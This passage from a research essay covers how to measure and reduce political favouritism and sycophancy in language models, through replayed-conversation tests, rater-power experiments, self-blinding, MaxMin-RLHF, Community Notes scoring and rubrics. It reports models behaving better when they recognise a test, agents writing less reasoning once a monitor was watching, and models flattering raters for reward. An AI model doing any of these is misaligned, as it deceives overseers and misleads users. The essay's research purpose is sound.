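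A test of favouritism could use the same method, starting from real messages about contested subjects and changing only the sentence that reveals the user's faction. The edit might look artificial, so researchers should check that a detector doesn't flag the edited messages more often than the originals. Replaying earlier parts of a conversation can also cause problems. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that traces of the model that wrote a conversation still affected test detection after researchers had replaced as many as nine of the latest messages. It recommends using conversations from the same model family as the judging model, or from a family that reacts similarly. Earlier replies may also have begun to flatter the user. Using only a user's opening message avoids both problems but provides weaker cues.

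Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, and were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but much less accurate than one would want for judging a single model.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that companies should measure it directly. To measure it for favouritism, researchers could ask the same questions in replayed conversations and in an obvious test of bias. If favouritism is 0.6 in the first and 0.1 in the second, the model probably behaves better when it recognises a test, and an audit that used only the obvious version would miss most of the problem. If it is 0.6 in both, recognition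 probably matters little for this behaviour, even if the model recognises the test 96% of the time. A null result in an obvious test is weak evidence, and a positive result is also open to doubt because models sometimes treat a stated preference as a trap and deliberately choose the other side.

### Varying which faction has power

The ratings can show that a model favours A without showing why. The model may be seeking A's approval, or it may have learned a stereotype of how to talk to people like A's members, either from human writing or from training. One way to separate these explanations is to keep the user's faction the same while changing whose ratings appear to matter.

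In this version, the model receives a cue for A or B as before. It also learns that a panel will rate its answer and that the ratings will help decide which model the developer releases. In half of the trials the panel consists of A's members, and in the other half it consists of B's. Suppose the gains, measured against the original answers without a cue, are as follows:

| | A's ratings count | B's ratings count |
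|---|---|---|
| Gain for A when the user belongs to A | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Gain for B when the user belongs to B | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Across the two panels, the gains still average 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. But each group gains more when its own ratings count, A by 0.6 and B by 0.4, so the average effect of power is 0.5 points. A model that relied only on a stereotype of the user would produce 0.8 in both cells of the top row and 0.2 in both cells of the bottom row. The example fits a mixture, since the answers respond to power but A still does better overall.

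Some trials should leave out the user's faction. If the model's answer to an anonymous user still shifts towards whichever faction is on the panel, the model can't be relying on a stereotype of the user. It could still be relying on a stereotype of the panel, writing for conservatives because conservatives will read the answer. To check this, researchers could tell the model in some trials that the same panel will read the answer but that the panel's ratings won't affect anything. Only a difference between these answers and the ones written when ratings count is evidence that the model responds to the panel's power.

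A model may reasonably take "this panel will decide" as an instruction to please the panel, so each prompt should ask for the model's most accurate and complete answer, whoever is judging. Both versions should also mention an evaluator equally prominently, because mentioning oversight can by itself change a model's output. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

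The closest published precedent is *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which tested models on 1,350 pairs of political prompts while varying labels that described the evaluation. The labels didn't set rival factions against each other, and another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers. Because a model closely related to Haiku had produced the training examples, the paper presents its results as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size. Using human raters from both factions would avoid that particular problem.

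Telling the model who has power also makes the test easier to recognise. Researchers who can retrain the model can change its beliefs about its judges less conspicuously with the contrastive belief method. If neither method finds an effect of power, the model probably isn't reasoning about whom to please, but training on ratings may still have caused the favouritism. For example, the model that learned to respond to users' favourite colour might well have kept doing so after learning that their ratings no longer counted.

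## Reducing the reward for taking sides

Training rewards a model for tailoring its answers to a faction only if the prompt helps predict who will judge the reply. A developer can prevent that prediction by sending each reply to randomly chosen raters instead of the person who asked. In the 60/40 example, a question that sounds like faction B would then reach a member of B only 40% of the time and a member of A 60% of the time. Both shares are below the 75% at which taking a side becomes the better strategy, so the balanced answer earns the most reward however the question is worded. Random assignment also keeps the question's subject from revealing who the rater will be, as it would if nurses rated all the medical answers. For the same reason, the developer should keep any information about the rater out of the prompt.

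Developers also want feedback from users, who judge replies to their own questions. Suppose that a share s of the ratings comes from the people who asked and the rest from random raters, and that the wording always reveals the asker's faction. When a member of A asks, the probability that the judge belongs to A is

s + 0.6(1 − s)

which exceeds 75% when s is above 37.5%. For a member of B, the 0.6 becomes 0.4 and the threshold rises to about 58%. If askers supplied half of the ratings, the model would earn the most by siding with A's members and giving B's members a balanced answer. Adding some independent raters is therefore not enough, and too few of them can turn even-handed tailoring into favouritism.

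Random assignment doesn't protect a minority from a majority's taste, which can win even without a cue if the factions care little for balance.

Strangers may also misjudge what the asker needed. A rater who doesn't know that a ten-year-old asked the question might mark down a suitably simple answer. The developer can tell raters the asker's age, expertise or purpose, but not the asker's politics, and ask them to judge whether the answer suits that person. This keeps most of the useful personalisation, though some facts, such as religion, can be relevant to a good answer and also suggest the asker's faction.

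### Letting a model answer without the cue

After training, a developer can remove the cue before the model answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares this with telling a model to ignore the cue. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and gave each party's account in full. They labelled one account as the user's and the other as the opponent's, then asked the model which side it would take. They also swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

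The two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, are now dated. The log-odds of supporting a position were higher when it belonged to the user, by an average of 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. For a dispute on which GPT-4.1 would otherwise be undecided, a gap of 9.3 would raise the probability of supporting a position from about 1% to 99%. However, GPT-4.1 favoured the opponent in a minority of disputes.

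Instructions worked poorly. Qwen's gap stayed above 11 whatever the researchers told it. Asking GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic produced a gap of −5.9, so it now favoured the opponent. In a separate test on 65 decisions about people, such as loan applications, the researchers asked the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. Asking this moved their answers further from the ones they gave when they really didn't know.

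The researchers then gave each dispute to a fresh copy of the model, with random letters in place of "my side" and "their side", and showed the copy's verdict to the original. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79% of the time, and the bias towards the user became much smaller. Some bias remained because GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. Qwen showed a similar difference, although its published rates are inconsistent (85% overall, but 94% and 89% for the two kinds of verdict).

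Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A simpler explanation may be that the models combined the copy's verdict with their own biased reading of the dispute, which would lead them to reject more of the unwelcome verdicts without being aware of it. In either case, using the copy's answer directly would be safer than letting the original model overrule it.

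The developer would also have to do the redacting, because in the disputes Qwen almost never consulted a copy unprompted, and GPT-4.1 often left out information the copy needed. Replacing "my side" with a letter is easy, but a political message may reveal its writer's faction in every sentence, and rewriting it to hide this could change the question.

Blinding could remove useful adaptation along with favouritism. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing facts about a person. As a compromise, a blinded copy could settle the facts and recommendations, and a second step could then adapt the vocabulary and examples to the user. Someone would still have to check that the second step hadn't dropped an unwelcome point. The blinded copy would also need to see any fact about the user that should change the recommendation, such as an allergy.

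### Scoring an answer by its least satisfied faction

Another approach is for the developer to leave the cue in place but give each answer the score of the faction that likes it least, rather than the average over raters.

| Answer | Value to A | Value to B | Average over all raters | Least satisfied faction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's side | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Balanced | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
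| B's side | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Even if the model correctly identifies who is asking, siding with that person earns 0 and a balanced answer earns 1.5. This works only if both factions rate every answer. If only A's members rate the replies to A's questions, the least satisfied faction is A itself, and taking A's side earns 2 again.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed an early training method based on this principle. It doesn't need to know the raters' affiliations:

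1. The method starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts his or her choices.
2. It retrains each reward model on its assigned raters and repeats the sorting until the groups settle.
3. It finds the group for which the main model currently earns the lowest average reward.
4. It adjusts the main model to raise that group's reward, then checks again which group is lowest.

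The minimum here applies to each group's average over all prompts, not to each answer, which leaves a loophole. Suppose both factions valued balance at only 0.9. A model that took A's side on half of the prompts and B's on the other half would give each faction an average of 1, higher than the 0.9 it would get from balanced answers. The model could do this while telling 90% of askers what their own faction wanted to hear. Applying the minimum to each answer separately would close the loophole.

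In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. In three pairs of groups, a language model trained with that reward model beat the original model about 45% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 56–60% for MaxMin-RLHF. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group. Training with a single reward model based on equal numbers raised the win rate to 52–54%, so the fairer comparison shows a smaller advantage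 for MaxMin-RLHF. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points.

Small factions remain a problem for MaxMin-RLHF because it learns each group's preferences separately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly when it made up less than about 20% of the raters. Its own method learns common features of a good answer from all the raters' choices, and uses each group's data only to estimate how much that group cares about each feature. This improved win rates by up to 20%. *APPA* (2026) instead adapts how it combines the groups' scores during training, and reports the lowest group score alongside the average.

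All of these methods need scores that mean the same thing in every group. Suppose B's members rate every answer two points below their real opinion. A balanced answer then scores −0.5 with B, while an answer that takes B's side scores 0 with both factions, so the rule selects the answer that takes B's side. This happens whenever B's members lower their ratings by more than 1.5 points. Pairwise choices don't solve the problem, because they show how much a group prefers one answer to another but not how satisfied it is overall. The developer could measure each group's gain over a fixed reference answer, but someone would then have to choose that answer.

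### How Community Notes scores agreement across viewpoints

The best-known system that rewards agreement between opponents is Community Notes, in which volunteers on the social network X write and rate notes about misleading posts. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, describe its scoring model. It predicts the rating that rater u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

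predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i(u) is the rater's leniency.
- i(n) is the note's helpfulness.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side.

The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. Only i(n) determines whether the public sees the note, and it has to reach 0.40.

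Suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the baseline is 0.5, left-leaning raters are at −1 and right-leaning raters are at +1. If 90 right-leaning raters call a note helpful and 10 left-leaning raters call it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9. But i(n) can be zero, because giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 explains every rating: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for right-leaning raters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for left-leaning raters. If both sides call a note helpful, its viewpoint can't explain the ratings, and i(n) has to rise towards 0.5.

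If only right-leaning raters have seen the note, either explanation fits. The algorithm handles this by penalising the square of i(n) five times as heavily as the square of f(n). In the example, an i(n) of about 0.08 and an f(n) of about 0.42 make up the missing 0.5 with the smallest penalty, so the note stays hidden.

This rule is similar, but not identical, to the least-satisfied rule. If A and B are equally far from the centre, the note term depends on the midpoint between their opinions of the answer, regardless of each faction's size. In the 60/40 example, that midpoint is 1 for either side's answer and 1.5 for the balanced answer, so the balanced answer wins. It would lose if both factions valued it below 1.

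The researchers tested the notes on Twitter users outside the programme. People who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a large majority of raters. The team had also used that survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% figure may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey with new notes and a lower threshold, the reduction was 26%.

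*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the note score to train language models. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, then calculate the expected i(n) as the reward. The paper, some of whose authors work on Community Notes at X, does not test the idea. A related system called Supernotes, described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), has a model write several notes and selects among them by estimating how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge them, without changing the model itself.

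Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer that relied on prompts, web search and filters on X itself. They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters. An answer can therefore score higher on average across viewpoints while barely improving among raters on one side.

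### Blandness and vetoes

A model rewarded for winning everyone's approval may learn to offend nobody. Li, De and colleagues warn that AI notes could converge on a bland style, and suggest also rewarding drafts that try a new framing or line of research. The survey by Stray and colleagues found, for every issue, an answer that both sides approved of, so bland answers aren't inevitable. But agreement is hard to reach. On X, only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study reached "helpful" status. A social network can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot usually has to answer.

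A more serious difficulty is that a mistaken faction can veto the truth. Suppose a study has settled a factual question in A's favour, and the model can choose between three answers:

| Answer | Value to A | Value to B | States the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Accurate and respectful of B's concerns | 1.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Vague | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

The least-satisfied rule selects the vague answer. To avoid this, the developer can first reject answers that fail a check for accuracy and completeness, then apply the rule to the rest, where it selects the respectful answer. *Position* (2026) argues for this order, with a non-negotiable objective floor ahead of pluralism, and accepts that the floor would exclude many preferences people actually have.

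The floor has to come from something other than the factions' approval. Li, De and colleagues point out that a model trained to maximise helpfulness ratings might write persuasive but false notes, and that raters may find these harder to detect as models improve. No check can settle questions of value, so the floor helps little there and the veto remains.

### When raters vote strategically

Rules that protect a dissatisfied faction give it a reason to exaggerate. In the 60/40 example, B's members could rate both the balanced answer and A's side −2. Those two answers would then score −2 under the least-satisfied rule, and B's side would win with 0. Correcting for each rater's average severity would not remove this exaggeration, because B's members would be lowering their ratings only for particular answers, not for every answer as an honestly strict rater would.

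Community Notes has already faced organised voting. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked its followers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status but lost it after about a day. The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though other raters might have changed the result. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

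*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF can reward dishonest ratings. It also shows that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, ruin the result of another method, which maximises average welfare. The rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, and so gains influence over the features that matter.

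Removing the incentive completely can greatly reduce average welfare. If honesty is always every rater's best choice, then with k raters the method may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore aim only to ensure that raters gain almost nothing by being dishonest, and they achieve this under some restrictive assumptions. They estimate how much each rater cares about each feature and take the median across raters. If three raters' true weights for a feature are 1, 2 and 3, and the third claims 100 instead, the average jumps from 2 to about 34 but the median stays at 2. However, a median across all raters would favor A in the 60/40 example, because A's members are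 the majority. A developer could take medians within each faction and then compare the factions, which would limit the influence of a lone exaggerator but not of a coordinated campaign.

Screening raters makes sabotage harder, but it can also exclude honest dissenters. The original Community Notes algorithm excluded people whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with a rule about the notes people had written, this removed roughly half of the raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) criticizes the model for giving the remaining raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology, and proposes a version that accounts for quality to resist manipulation. In AI training, assigning answers to raters at random also offers some protection, because members of a campaign can't choose which answers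 they judge.

### Rubrics and published rules

A developer can also reduce the role of approval by scoring answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do. For a contested question, it might credit accurate claims, the strongest evidence on each side, and a description of each position that its supporters would recognise. Suppose that a perfect cue gives a one-sided answer a lead of 0.5 in approval, as in the 60/40 example, while the rubric puts the balanced answer 2 points ahead. If the rubric has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, balance earns more when

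2w > 0.5(1 − w)

or when the rubric makes up more than 20% of the reward.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* gives an example of such a reward. An AI judge rates an answer's slant from 1 to 5, with 3 as balanced. A balanced answer earns 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. The judge also awards 0, 1 or 3 points for helpfulness. If one adds the scores, a balanced and helpful answer earns 7, while a balanced but useless one earns 4, the same as a helpful but strongly slanted one. The helpfulness score therefore discourages the neutral but empty answers that a reward for balance alone might produce.

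Rewarding balance can still create false balance when the evidence favours one side. A rubric should therefore have graders check facts before fairness, and credit the model for explaining what the other side believes without requiring it to endorse that side's errors.

A rubric also shifts power to whoever writes and applies it. If the grader detects unfairness to liberals more reliably than unfairness to conservatives, the model can earn reward by treating conservatives worse. Experiments on o3 suggest that training may make a model more responsive to its grader, so replacing human raters with a grader doesn't remove the incentive to please a judge. Developers can have members of several factions check the grader's scores, and keep a separate human panel whose ratings never enter training. The panel should also look for subtler concessions, since filtering out openly harmful replies led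 one model to steer users away from bookings instead.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's paired requests set a standard for political even-handedness. Published standards like these help an auditor decide whether a difference between two answers follows a legitimate instruction or needs another explanation. Publication also lets people who disagree with the developer's choices criticize them.

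A rule changes a model's behaviour only to the extent that training or instructions enforce it. OpenAI was already using agreement with its published rules as one of its reward signals when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. Grok had instructions to look for sources representing all sides, yet it searched for Elon Musk's opinion. Developers therefore need to test whether the model follows the rule when different people ask the questions and judge the answers.

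### Deciding which factions count

Every method that protects factions needs a way to identify them. MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from raters' choices, but researchers must decide how many to look for. Community Notes avoids fixed groups by placing people on a scale, but according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), its main model uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting. If that dimension mostly separates left from right, an answer could earn a high score while dividing religious and secular people, or physicians and patients.

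Finer divisions create the opposite danger, because under the least-satisfied rule a faction with 2% of the raters has as much power to block an answer as one with 60%. The gameable users in the user-feedback study would have been such a faction, and protecting their preferences would have meant giving weight to answers that encouraged harmful habits. A minimum group size would exclude some tiny groups, but also some vulnerable minorities. A better test is whether a group's preference meets the floor for accuracy and safety, which must apply to large groups as well.

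A developer that refuses to name any factions is still deciding how to group evaluators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that pooling the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors is already a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it deliberately. A developer could publish the groups it uses, let outsiders propose others, and repeat the scoring with several plausible divisions. If the balanced answer scores highest under all of them, the choice of factions matters little. If the top answer changes between divisions, the developer should disclose that and say which division it used.

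Even if the set of factions is fair, users needn't all get the same answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. A model that gives the best case for gun control when a user asks for it is following a legitimate request. The developer can reward that answer for being accurate and persuasive, and reward an equally good case for the other side when someone asks for it. The least-satisfied rule is better suited to requests for an overview, where the user hasn't asked the model to take a side.
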